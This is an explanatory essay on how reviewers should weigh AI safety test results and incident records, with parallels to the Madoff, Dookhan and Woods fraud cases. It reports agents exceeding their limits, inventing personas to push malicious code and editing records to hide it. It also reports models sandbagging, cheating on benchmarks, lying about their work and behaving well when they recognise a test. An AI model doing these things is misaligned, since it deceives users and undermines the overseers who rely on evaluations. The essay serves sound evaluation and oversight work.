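METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped limits and used some deception, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its transcripts or other logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases.

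The catalogue includes only incidents that somebody discovered. If ten of every hundred incidents involved erasure so effective that nobody noticed anything, the catalogue would contain none of those ten. Finding no effective erasure among the 44 incidents is therefore almost worthless as evidence about perfect erasure. In a random sample of 44, the same finding would suggest that effective erasure happens in fewer than about 7% of such incidents. The finding is better evidence about clumsy or partial erasure, which people would probably notice.

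METR's method of gathering cases also limits the sample. Eighteen came from its own tests, 24 from public documents, and two from companies that reported them anonymously. Of the public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its models, which probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes more than how its models behave. METR acknowledges that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

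The July attack went beyond what the catalogue describes. As far as the reviewers could tell, the agents still did not erase evidence of their earlier actions, but they added false entries to the record that investigators later used.

### A warning from network traffic

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a case that staff discovered through network traffic, not by reading a transcript. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was comparing seven models on a hacking exercise and had deliberately given them internet access. On July 28, 2026, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began examining the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

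The institute then reviewed the transcripts of all 122 runs with automated scans and expert readers. It identified 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious sequence, the agent invented several people to pressure a project's maintainer into accepting its code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

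Nothing suggests that AISI's transcripts were false. They contained evidence of the behaviour, which had begun on July 25, but nobody was watching the runs closely enough to notice it. Staff used the traffic record to identify which run to examine, then read the transcripts to find out what the agent had done. AISI says the alert came from general security monitoring, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation in real time.

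The detection also involved some luck. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, which hosted the project. Since the institute allowed ordinary internet use, an agent that did the same things over a normal connection might not have set off the alarm. A network log with no alerts would then have been weak evidence that the agents had behaved properly, even though no agent had altered it.

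## Weighing clean safety tests and very high scores

AISI's agents misbehaved during a test, which is how people found out. A model that recognises a test could instead behave well until the test is over. The transcripts would be authentic, complete and accurate, but a reviewer who relied on them could still be wrong about how the model acts elsewhere.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being unsafe, meaning that it would do serious harm in some situation it will meet in use. A safety test catches 90% of the unsafe models that do not recognise it as a test, and safe models always pass. Out of 1,000 models, 900 are safe and pass. The other 100 are unsafe, and 10 of them pass if none recognise the test. A pass then lowers the chance that a model is unsafe from 10% to 10/910, or about 1%.

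Now suppose an unsafe model recognises the test 80% of the time and then behaves well. Of the 100 unsafe models, 80 pass because they recognise the test, and 2 of the other 20 pass because the test misses them. The risk after a pass is 82/982, or about 8%. The likelihood ratio in favour of safety drops from 10 to about 1.2.

| Unsafe models that recognise the test | Unsafe models that pass | Risk after a pass |
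|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 28% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 55% | 5.8% |
| 80% | 82% | 8.4% |
| 95% | 95.5% | 9.6% |

Making the test stricter hardly helps. If 80% of unsafe models recognise the test, catching all the others would still leave a risk of 8.2%. Keeping the original test but halving the share that recognise it to 40% would lower the risk to 4.9%.

Running more tests helps only if a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested varies from one test to the next. If an unsafe model has an independent 80% chance of recognising each of ten tests, ten passes lower the risk to 1.5%. If 80% of unsafe models recognise all ten and the rest recognise none, ten passes leave the risk at 8.2%. The second case is probably more realistic when one team writes all the tests in the same style.

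A failed test keeps its full value as evidence, because an unsafe model that recognizes a test has no reason to fail it. A clean result is harder to weigh, because the calculation depends on how often unsafe models recognize tests, and nobody can observe that directly. Developers can only report how often their own model seems to notice that it is being tested.

### How often models recognise tests

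Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. It became hard to ignore in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic described the problem in the model's system card, the developer's report on how it tested the model and what it found. In about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model wrote that it suspected a test, and it generally behaved unusually well afterwards. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity it associated with this suspicion, misbehaviour became more common in some tests, so some of the good behaviour had depended on the model suspecting a test.

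By February 2026, models' awareness of being tested was interfering with outside testing. The critique *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* reports that the evaluation company Apollo Research could not produce meaningful results for Claude Opus 4.6 because the model's awareness was too high. It objects that Anthropic treated this as a procedural footnote when it should have been an alarm. The failure was certainly cause for alarm about the tests, but it was not evidence that the model was unsafe, since a safe model may recognise a test just as easily. When a test cannot give a result, the prior estimate of the model's safety should stay the same.

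METR (2026) reached a similar view when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, Anthropic's set of tests for harmful goals and behaviour. METR thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which is stronger evidence of low sensitivity than a general worry about awareness. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

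The newest figures come from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Anthropic now examined the model's internal activity as well as what it wrote. An investigator with tools for reading that activity went through each audit transcript, and a judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10 for awareness of being tested. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings connected this awareness to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

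These rates can't be compared with the 13% for Sonnet 4.5, which counted written suspicions. A reviewer also can't look up 43% in the table above, because it is a share of one model's transcripts, while the table uses the share of unsafe models that would recognise the test and behave well because of it. The critic's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. A model that thinks it is in a test may be more careful because somebody is watching, or more reckless because it thinks nobody can get hurt. In the second case, the test would make the model look worse than it is.

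A more basic flaw in counting written suspicions is that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. If a developer trained a model to stop mentioning tests, the rate would fall even if nothing else changed. Internal readings are an improvement, but they depend on how well the tools work and on the judge that interprets the results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes among the limitations listed in its contents that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

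The same gap affects tests for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had another Claude model grade transcripts for signs of it, and a researcher checked the randomly sampled transcripts that the grader marked as suspect. Anthropic reported no explicit sandbagging but added, in a passage that *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes, that sufficiently subtle sandbagging could easily escape such a check if the model did not put it into words.

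### What a model does once it knows

One way to measure the effect of awareness is to tell a model that it is in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports doing this with Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, in a honeypot, a staged task that tempts the model to take an illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

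After a drop of that size, a reviewer who saw only twenty clean runs could easily conclude that the problem was solved. A model that takes the shortcut in 34% of runs would produce twenty clean runs in a row about once in 4,000 attempts, but at 7% it would do so 23% of the time.

The author calls the result tentative because the experiment took a couple of days, covered a single exercise, and used the sentence that had looked most promising in earlier work. Being told about a test is also different from suspecting one, and the sentence may have worked partly by hinting at what the testers wanted. Still, the difference between the two models is hard to attribute to the wording, because both read the same words.

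*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) counts unsanctioned actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they knew they were being evaluated.

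More runs of the same kind will not resolve this. Suppose a newer model behaved well in all 43 runs. If it misbehaved as often as Mythos 5, the chance of 43 clean runs would be about one in 24,000, so the reviewer could be confident that something had changed. But that result is about equally likely under both explanations, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1. To tell them apart, a tester would have to change how likely the model is to recognise the test, for instance by suppressing awareness as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, and see whether the good behaviour lasts. Looking only at runs with no sign of awareness is a weaker check, because those may also be the runs in which nothing tempted the model to misbehave.

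Training can make a test misleading even when the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested. A model trained on situations that resemble the test may learn to behave well only in those situations. Removing every clue that the test is artificial would not fix this. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report results on various alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. A reviewer should therefore ask whether anyone used the test, or anything like it, to train or select the model.

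### Low risk because ability is limited

In its August report, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (its models pursuing aims that people did not intend) from very low to low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests.

METR's October review agreed with the new judgement, but for reasons that lend little support to the clean tests. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They thought that Anthropic's report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, they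 also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A clean safety test is evidence about what a model is inclined to do, but a model with bad inclinations may be able to produce one too. If a model can't carry out a long, complicated plan unnoticed, its inclinations matter much less, so limited ability is a separate reason to conclude that the risk is low.

Anthropic's earlier argument about Opus 4.6 kept these points separate. According to METR, the company argued that its alignment assessment had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent goals, that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment, and that limits on the model's secret reasoning and long-term planning made ambitious harm very difficult. The clean assessment is reassuring only if the model couldn't hide such goals; otherwise, the lower rows of the table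 apply. The limits on secret reasoning and planning would lower the risk even if the assessment were worthless.

Suppose a model that passes its safety tests still has an 8% chance of being unsafe, and an unsafe model of its ability would have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. These figures are invented, but they give an overall risk of 0.16%. If the next model passes the same tests and also has an 8% chance of being unsafe, but an unsafe model of its ability would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk is 4%, or 25 times as high. An assurance based on a model's limited ability therefore has to be renewed for every new model. Anthropic's August report lists sudden changes in capability with scale among its limitations.

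Evidence that a model has limited ability can also be wrong, because testers may fail to bring out its full ability or the model may sandbag, meaning deliberately underperform. Sandbagging is hard to keep up on skills that customers pay for, since thousands of people are trying to make the model do its best. But few customers ask for skill at acting unobserved, so evidence about it comes mostly from the developer's own tests. In its August report, Anthropic separately claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and a reviewer who accepts METR's conclusion should examine that claim most closely.

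### Scores above what the answer key allows

The usual worry with a capability test is that a score is too high. If 10 of the 100 answers in the key are wrong, a model that knows the subject perfectly should score about 90. A model that scores 97 has matched at least seven wrong answers. It may have seen the key or found some other way to get its answers marked correct.

OpenAI looked for this in SWE-bench Verified, once the standard test of AI programming. The test has 500 problems taken from public software projects. A model sees a description of a fault and the existing code, and passes if its repair satisfies tests it cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Most of the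 flawed problems had tests that demanded a particular detail, such as a function name the description never mentioned, and many others tested for features the description left out.

If nobody could pass those 82 problems honestly, the highest honest score would be 418 out of 500, or about 84%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months but was still under that limit, so the total gave no warning. The warning came from 31 individual problems that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved, though the auditors considered them almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the project had added a parameter of that name around that version.

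Some hidden requirements can be guessed because programmers tend to choose similar names. If an honest solver could guess one in ten of them, it would pass about 8 of the 82 flawed problems. Passing 31 would require a success rate of nearly 40%, which is difficult to explain by guessing alone. OpenAI also found direct evidence of leaks. When it had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems, each could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of some of them. This could have happened without anyone cheating, since the problems and their solutions were public and developers train their models on public code.

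The 84% limit is approximate. OpenAI audited the problems that o3 tended to fail, but the 362 it usually solved may also include flawed problems, especially if o3, too, had seen the answers, so the true limit could be lower.

OpenAI then recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that one review found 200 broken tasks among the 731 in the public set (27.4%), and a separate review by human engineers found 249 (34.1%). The company estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If a model can legitimately pass only sound tasks, its score should not exceed about 70%, so 80.3% is about ten points too high.

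But some tasks were called broken because their tests check too little, so an incomplete repair can pass. The first review gave this as the problem for 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers gave it as the main problem for 9.4%. Counting these tasks as passable raises the limit to about 77% on the first review's figures and 75% on the engineers'. The top score is still 4 to 5 points higher, or roughly 26 to 37 tasks. Leaked answers could explain the difference, but so could good guesses at hidden requirements or reviewers who called tasks broken too readily. OpenAI found that leaks were much rarer and less serious in this test than in the older one, and no model could reproduce a whole repair word for word. The excess is a good reason to read the runs in question, but a reviewer should not treat it as proof of a leak.

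### Reading how a model passed

A model can also get a high score without any inside knowledge, by tampering with the test or exploiting a bug in the scorer. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) found that the agent had hacked the evaluation or cheated in some other way in at least 16% of the apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours. If a model appears to succeed at half of such tasks, and at least 16% of those successes involve cheating, its honest success rate is at most 42%.

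The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before* reports that METR recorded a higher rate of cheating for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other publicly tested model. The model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done. METR did not regard any of its estimates of the model's ability as reliable, however it counted the cheating. Counting every cheat as a success credits the model with work it did not do, but counting every cheat as a failure may underrate it, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating.

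Reviewers can tell which passes to count only by reading the transcripts, but they don't need to read many to find a common problem. If 16% of successes involve cheating, a random sample of twenty successes has a 97% chance of including at least one cheat. If the reviewer recognises only half of the cheats, the chance of noticing at least one is still 81%. Failed runs are also worth sampling, since they show whether the model lacked the skill or ran into a faulty test.

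Safety test results have to be read carefully. When peralice ran Fable 5.2 on a benchmark of honeypots, it cheated about 0% of the time in almost every exercise and about 10% overall. The next best model, Opus 5.5, cheated about 30% of the time. The automatic grader had marked some runs as cheating, but these looked like false alarms on a quick reading of what the model had written. A closer look showed that the model had lied. It claimed to have used slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the difference was large enough to matter. The grader's flags were correct, and the person reviewing them had been misled by relying on the model's account of its work. Checking that account against the code takes longer, but a score cannot replace that check.

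The same author then tried an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws, and Fable 5.2 cheated on it. Overall, the model seemed to lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. It had improved on exercises that a model could recognise as traps. If that holds up, the near-zero honeypot scores were accurate but are a poor guide to how the model behaves on ordinary tasks.

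### High scores that models earned

Models do improve, sometimes very quickly, so a reviewer who treats every excellent result as a leak goes too far. Much of the evidence for improvement doesn't depend on an answer key. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model designed three working electronic devices from scratch and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, which means writing it so that a computer can check every step. A model that had memorised the published proof would still have to supply the steps its human authors left out, and the checker would reject a wrong one. A reviewer would mainly need to confirm that the formal statement is the real theorem and that the proof uses no unjustified assumptions.

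The flawed programming tests support the same view once we set aside the suspicious passes. Suppose a model passes 400 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, including 31 of the flawed ones. That leaves 369 passes on the 418 problems that the audit did not find flawed, or 88%. Leaks may have helped with some of those too, and OpenAI concluded that further gains on the test no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real programming. But none of this shows that the model cannot program.

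Mowshowitz, commenting on the Opus 4.6 system card, argues that if a model aces every test for a property, people should either presume it has the property or admit that they needed better tests. This is fair as long as the testers decide beforehand what a perfect score would show. If a reviewer would not have accepted any score as evidence of ability, a high one gives them no reason to become suspicious. A developer that would have found a middling score reassuring should not dismiss a high one as an artefact.

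A perfect score is also less surprising when a test has become easy for the models taking it. If the answer key is correct, an honest and very able model should get full marks, just as very accurate witnesses should all agree. If an audit later finds that five answers in the key are wrong, the perfect score becomes a reason to ask how the model gave those same wrong answers.

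## Obtaining evidence the subject could not prepare

A reviewer who doubts a file will usually ask for more material, such as full transcripts, another week of logs or a written explanation. If the subject supplies that too, it may be worth very little. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer shaped the file. An honest developer can produce any given supporting document 95% of the time, and a dishonest one can do so 90% of the time because it can write whatever it needs. Each document then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06 in favour of honesty. Ten of them raise the probability of honesty from 50% to 63%, even if the reviewer counts them as independent. A single record from a company the developer does not control would raise it from 50% to 95%, if such records support true stories 95% of the time and false ones 5% of the time.

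Outside confirmation is evidence that the reviewer obtains directly from a source the subject does not control. If no such source exists, the reviewer can have someone repeat work without the subject knowing which work was chosen, or demand something the subject could not have foreseen.

### Bernard Madoff's steady returns

Bernard Madoff ran a well-known stockbroking firm in New York and also managed money for investors. He claimed to buy shares in large American companies and to limit the risk with options, but he was running a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with the money of later ones. He confessed in December 2008, and a judge sentenced him to 150 years in prison.

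The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment firms, had received six substantive complaints about Madoff's business since 1992. It had carried out two investigations and three examinations without ever checking his trades with an independent third party. The SEC's inspector general, H. David Kotz, reported these findings to a Senate committee in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), after his office had searched about 3.7 million emails and questioned 122 people.

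Many of the warnings were about returns that were too steady. The first complaint concerned a company that had placed all its investors' money through Madoff. It offered "100%" safe investments and claimed years of consistent gains without a loss. In 2003 a hedge fund manager pointed out that Madoff's returns had not correlated with the stock market for over ten years, and that nobody else could reproduce them with the same strategy. Another complaint, whose 2005 version listed about 30 warning signs, called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely".

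Madoff's steady returns were a good reason to investigate him, but they did little to show whether he was front-running or running a Ponzi scheme. The SEC's examiners concentrated on front-running, in which a broker profits by trading just ahead of customers' orders, and a successful front-runner might also report high, steady returns. Checking whether the shares existed would have distinguished the two at once, because a front-runner really buys shares and Madoff did not.

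| When | Possible outside check | What the SEC did |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Records of the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which tracks who holds US securities | Obtained the DTC records from Madoff |
| 2003–04 | Trading data from the NASD, the brokers' own regulator | Drafted a letter but never sent it |
| 2005 | Barclays, which Madoff said cleared trades for his London brokers | Learned that his account showed no recent activity, but did not follow up |
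| 2006 investigation | The NASD's record of his options on a chosen date | Learned that there were none, but took no further steps |
| 2006 investigation | European firms that were supposedly on the other side of his trades | Drafted a letter but decided not to send it |

In two of these cases the outside source answered and contradicted Madoff. The reply from Barclays was less clear than it looks in the table, because the bank added that a British affiliate had a trading relationship with a Madoff company. There could therefore have been an innocent explanation, which one more letter could have tested. Kotz's office found that the examiners working on the case never saw the reply.

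ABA Journal recounts that when Madoff gave the SEC his DTC account number in 2006, he expected the agency to call DTC on Monday morning to check it and thought it was "the end, game over", but nobody called.

### What the clearing records showed

Consultants for the SEC Office of Inspector General later made the comparison that the examiners had not, and their findings appear in *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009). On January 26, 2005, Madoff's paperwork for one client fund showed 35,682,300 shares in 14 large companies. DTC's records showed that his firm held 90,200 shares in those companies, about one four-hundredth as many, and most of these probably belonged to his ordinary brokerage business.

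The consultants also compared trading volumes for four days in March 2005. For every stock they checked on every day, the trades Madoff reported to one fund manager were two to twelve times the total volume his firm had reported to the market. These market reports were weaker evidence than DTC's records, since Madoff's own firm submitted them. But they were harder to fake than client statements, which the firm could produce on its own, because a false market report would have needed a trading partner whose own reports agreed with it.

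Outside confirmation would not have settled everything. On some days Madoff claimed to hold a fund's whole portfolio in US Treasury bills, which foreign institutions can also hold, so no single source could have given a complete total. The consultants could not verify his options trading either, because their data were incomplete. The client funds and their auditors had no right to see the trading records, which only the SEC and a few market bodies could obtain. Some private firms still decided from the warning signs alone that investing with Madoff was unwise, but a regulator needs to know whether the shares exist before it acts.

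Kotz found no evidence that a financial or personal connection to Madoff influenced the examinations. They failed because the staff were inexperienced and had planned the work poorly. When examiners caught Madoff in contradictions, they asked him to explain them. He told one team that he had no advisory clients, then that he had four, then that he had "closer to 15". When examiners wanted to visit the client funds, a supervisor told them not to, apparently in part because he feared a lawsuit if the funds then withdrew their money. Staff never sent the NASD letter because they thought the data would take too long to review.

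The incomplete examinations also did harm. Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him, and some found this reassuring. A review that omits the decisive check may therefore make a false claim more credible than no review would.

### What auditors must do about doubtful documents

Auditors have detailed rules for getting evidence from outside sources. International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 505 defines an external confirmation as a response that a third party, such as a bank, sends directly to the auditor. The auditor decides what to ask and whom to ask, then sends the request. If the company handled the requests, it could divert them to an accomplice or write the replies itself.

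If the company's managers refuse to let the auditor contact someone, ISA 505 requires the auditor to ask why, look for evidence that the reason is valid, reconsider the risk of fraud, and seek the information in another way. If the refusal is unreasonable, or the other methods fail, the auditor must inform the people who oversee the managers and consider what this means for the audit opinion. An AI reviewer could follow the same steps when a developer will not let its cloud supplier answer questions, which would be more useful than ignoring the refusal or assuming guilt.

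The standard also warns about confirmation requests that ask the third party to reply only if it disagrees. Silence may mean that the figures are right or that nobody read the request.

The older version of ISA 240, the auditing standard on fraud, told auditors that they could accept records as genuine unless they had reason to believe otherwise. The revised version, which applies to financial periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026, removes that reassurance from the requirement. Auditors must still investigate further when something suggests that a document is not authentic, or that somebody has changed its terms without telling them. They can do this by asking the third party directly or consulting an expert. They must also make some of their procedures unpredictable, because managers who know which accounts the auditor always checks can keep fraud out of those accounts.

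US auditing rules now address the mistake the SEC made in 1992, when it took DTC's records from Madoff. Under AS 1105, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard on audit evidence, auditors of American public companies need not be experts in authenticating documents, but they must respond if a document looks doubtful. An amendment for financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025 covers electronic information that a company received from outside and then passed to the auditor, such as a bank's data file. The auditor must find out where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it, then test either whether the company changed it or whether the company's controls would have prevented improper changes.

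The same distinction applies to AI incidents. A cloud company's billing file is outside confirmation if the company sends it straight to the reviewer, but it is a document from the developer if the developer downloads and forwards it, even though the two files may be identical.

### Outside records of an AI incident

According to the firm's mail log, the clerk's account sent the leaked document at 14:03:55. The reviewer wants to know whether the agent was using that account. Several other companies may hold relevant records.

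| Record | Who may hold it | What it could show | What may get in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-ins to the clerk's account | The company that runs the firm's login service | Which device or address was using the account | The firm's administrators, or the agent, may have been able to change it |
| Usage and billing for the agent | The company that supplies the AI model | Whether the agent was running at 14:03 | Bills may show only hourly or daily totals |
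| Delivery of the email | The recipient's mail provider | When the message arrived and how large it was | The provider may need consent or a court order |
| Network traffic | The firm's internet provider | Whether that much data left the firm | Encryption hides the contents, and providers may delete the records quickly |

These records differ greatly in value. The delivery record would confirm that the leak happened, which nobody disputes. The billing record could clear the agent if it showed no activity at that minute, but activity would be only weak evidence against the agent, because the mail log already shows that it had the file open. The sign-in record is the most useful, because if it shows that the clerk's account was in use from the server that runs the agent, the story about the clerk's mistake becomes very doubtful.

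A reviewer should ask who wrote each record as well as who holds it. Some outside companies only store what a customer's system sends them, so their copy, like a signed log, will repeat any entry that was false from the start. A record the company made from its own observations, such as a count of the requests it received, does not have this weakness.

Few AI reviewers can compel a supplier to answer. The simplest solution is for the subject to sign a letter authorising its suppliers to reply directly to the reviewer. This is a small burden for an honest firm, although the firm may reasonably want to exclude other customers' data and trade secrets. The reviewer's first request should be to preserve records, because many will not exist a month later.

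The method works less well on the largest developers. A firm that rents its AI from another company leaves records with that company, but a developer that trains and runs a model in its own data centres may leave no detailed records with anyone else. Outsiders then have evidence only of what entered or left the developer's systems, as Hugging Face did in July.

### Annie Dookhan's output

When work takes place entirely inside one organisation, a reviewer may have to repeat it to check the result. False results can last a long time when nobody does this, as happened at two American crime laboratories.

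Annie Dookhan was a chemist at a Massachusetts state laboratory that tested suspected drugs for criminal cases. The Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General's *Investigation of the Drug Laboratory at the William A. Hinton State Laboratory* (2014) reports that she analysed 8,391 samples in 2004, while the next most productive chemist averaged 3,640 a year. After a Supreme Court decision in June 2009, chemists had to spend much more time testifying, and everyone's output fell, but hers soon recovered. In 2010 she spent more than 200 hours in court and still analysed 6,466 samples, almost twice as many as the next chemist.

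High output has innocent explanations. Another chemist had reached 595 samples in one month by testing mostly marijuana, which is quick to test. But Dookhan's samples included many powders, which take longer.

Dookhan's colleagues noticed her numbers, and in December 2009 the evidence office supervisor, Elisabeth O'Brien, raised them with the laboratory's supervisor, Charles Salemi. He decided Dookhan was rushing and proposed moving a senior chemist into her room. The division's director, Julianne Nassif, refused and instead ordered an audit of one month's paperwork. The audit found missing results, which Salemi and O'Brien considered a minor problem, but it did not cover the underlying test data. For one of the audited samples, two runs on the confirming instrument had found no cocaine before a third gave a strong positive result.

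Another chemist, Michael Lawler, thought of a better check. One of the tests for cocaine uses up a chemical mixture and leaves behind a microscope slide, so he secretly watched how much of the mixture Dookhan used and how many slides she threw away. This was evidence she would not have thought to prepare. When he took his suspicions to the chemists' union, an official warned him about defaming a colleague, and he stopped raising them. A third chemist noticed that the confirming instrument's results differed from Dookhan's preliminary results unusually often. He told his supervisor, who passed this on to Salemi only after a more obvious breach was discovered.

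That breach came in June 2011, when the evidence office discovered Dookhan had 90 samples that nobody had signed out to her. Her managers saw blank lines in the logbook where the signatures should have been. By the next day someone had filled them in with an earlier date and the initials of an evidence officer who had not been at work in between. The managers recognised the forgery only because they had already seen the blanks. A reviewer should therefore copy a record before asking anyone to explain it.

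Even then, management moved Dookhan to a desk job and told nobody outside the building for more than five months. Nobody retested the 90 samples to check her results. The laboratory closed in August 2012, after she admitted tampering with samples. According to the Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General, the state's highest court dismissed over 21,000 drug convictions in 2017 because of her misconduct.

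### Yvonne Woods's missing values

Yvonne Woods worked for 29 years at the Colorado Bureau of Investigation, where she tested DNA. One step in the testing measures how much DNA a sample contains. The analyst also tests a reagent blank, a tube that has gone through the whole process with no sample in it. If DNA turns up in the blank, something may have contaminated the batch, and the analyst has to stop and find out why.

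In September 2023 an intern collecting old data for a research project found a case from 2018 in which a measured amount of DNA was missing. The instrument calculates that amount from another number, which it also reports, and that number was present. The manufacturer confirmed that the instrument could not report this number without the amount. The instrument's data pass into the analyst's workbook automatically, so somebody must have deleted the amount by hand. *Report of Investigation* (Hassenstab, 2024) describes the internal inquiry that followed the intern's discovery.

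By February 2024 the laboratory had found 227 instances of changed or deleted data, affecting 656 cases. The largest group, 443 cases, involved altered readings from reagent blanks. Deleting or reducing a reading made a batch look clean and saved the time an investigation would have taken.

Colleagues had seen signs of this much earlier. One noticed missing data during a review in 2014 or 2015, but the laboratory opened no formal inquiry. In 2018 another reviewer took data directly from the instrument, compared them with Woods's workbook and found that Woods had deleted values. The laboratory removed her from casework for a few months. In 2021 a quality manager closed the matter after a supervisor said there had been no further instances, but the later inquiry found altered readings in a batch from 2020.

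The reviewer's method in 2018 was right, because Woods could change her workbook but not the data on the instrument. The mistake was to use it once and then rely on people's word. Ordinary review could sometimes catch a deleted value, which leaves a gap, but not a value that Woods had replaced with a plausible one. By 2023 the comparison was no longer possible in some cases, because the laboratory had not backed up all the instruments' data.

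Repeating the test would not always have helped either. The investigators suspected that Woods had diluted or replaced some of the blanks, in which case a second test would correctly show them to be clean. In a few cases she had used up the evidence, so there was nothing left to test. A retest measures the sample as it is now, so it can check the earlier result only if nobody has changed the sample.

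Woods pleaded guilty in June 2026 to four felonies: cybercrime, perjury, forgery and attempting to influence a public servant, according to the First Judicial District Attorney's Office's *Former CBI Lab Analyst Missy Woods Pleads Guilty* (2026). On September 8 a judge sentenced her to 10 years in prison. The Associated Press' *Former Colorado crime analyst gets 10-year prison sentence for manipulating DNA data* (2026) reports that a court has vacated at least one murder conviction, that prosecutors intend to retry the case, and that the response could cost the state more than $11 million. More than 1,000 cases are now in doubt, according to JURIST's *Former Colorado DNA analyst pleads guilty in evidence-tampering scandal* (2026).

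It is still unclear who else knew. In November the American Civil Liberties Union and the Exoneration Project asked Colorado's Supreme Court to hold the state accountable for an alleged cover-up. The Denver Focal's *ACLU Seeks Supreme Court Review of Colorado DNA Scandal, Alleges Years-Long Cover-Up* (2026) summarises their claim that supervisors knew of the fraud years before it came out. The internal report confirms that the laboratory knew about deleted values in 2018, but the alleged cover-up has not been proven.

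### Blind tests in Houston

Crime laboratories have long given their analysts proficiency tests, but the analysts usually know they are being tested. Dookhan could have tested a proficiency sample carefully and still skipped the tests on real ones. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) describes a system in which made-up cases enter the normal flow of work and analysts do not know whether a case is real. Its quality staff prepare the made-up cases and know the right answers.

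The programme began in 2015. By 2018 the centre had submitted 973 blind samples, and analysts had completed 901 and recognised only 51 as tests. For blood alcohol testing, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* reports 317 cases between September 2015 and July 2018, 89 with no alcohol and 228 with known amounts. The samples without alcohol matter most to an innocent driver. If the laboratory wrongly found alcohol in 2% of clean samples, testing 89 of them would have an 83% chance of revealing at least one such error.

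Firearms examiners compare bullets or cartridge cases to decide whether they came from the same gun. In 51 blind cases between December 2015 and June 2021, examiners made 570 judgements, and none was unsatisfactory. But about 40% of the comparisons that had a definite right answer ended as inconclusive. An examiner who reaches no conclusion cannot name the wrong gun, so the absence of unsatisfactory judgements is partly due to caution. It does not show how often these examiners would be wrong if they always had to choose.

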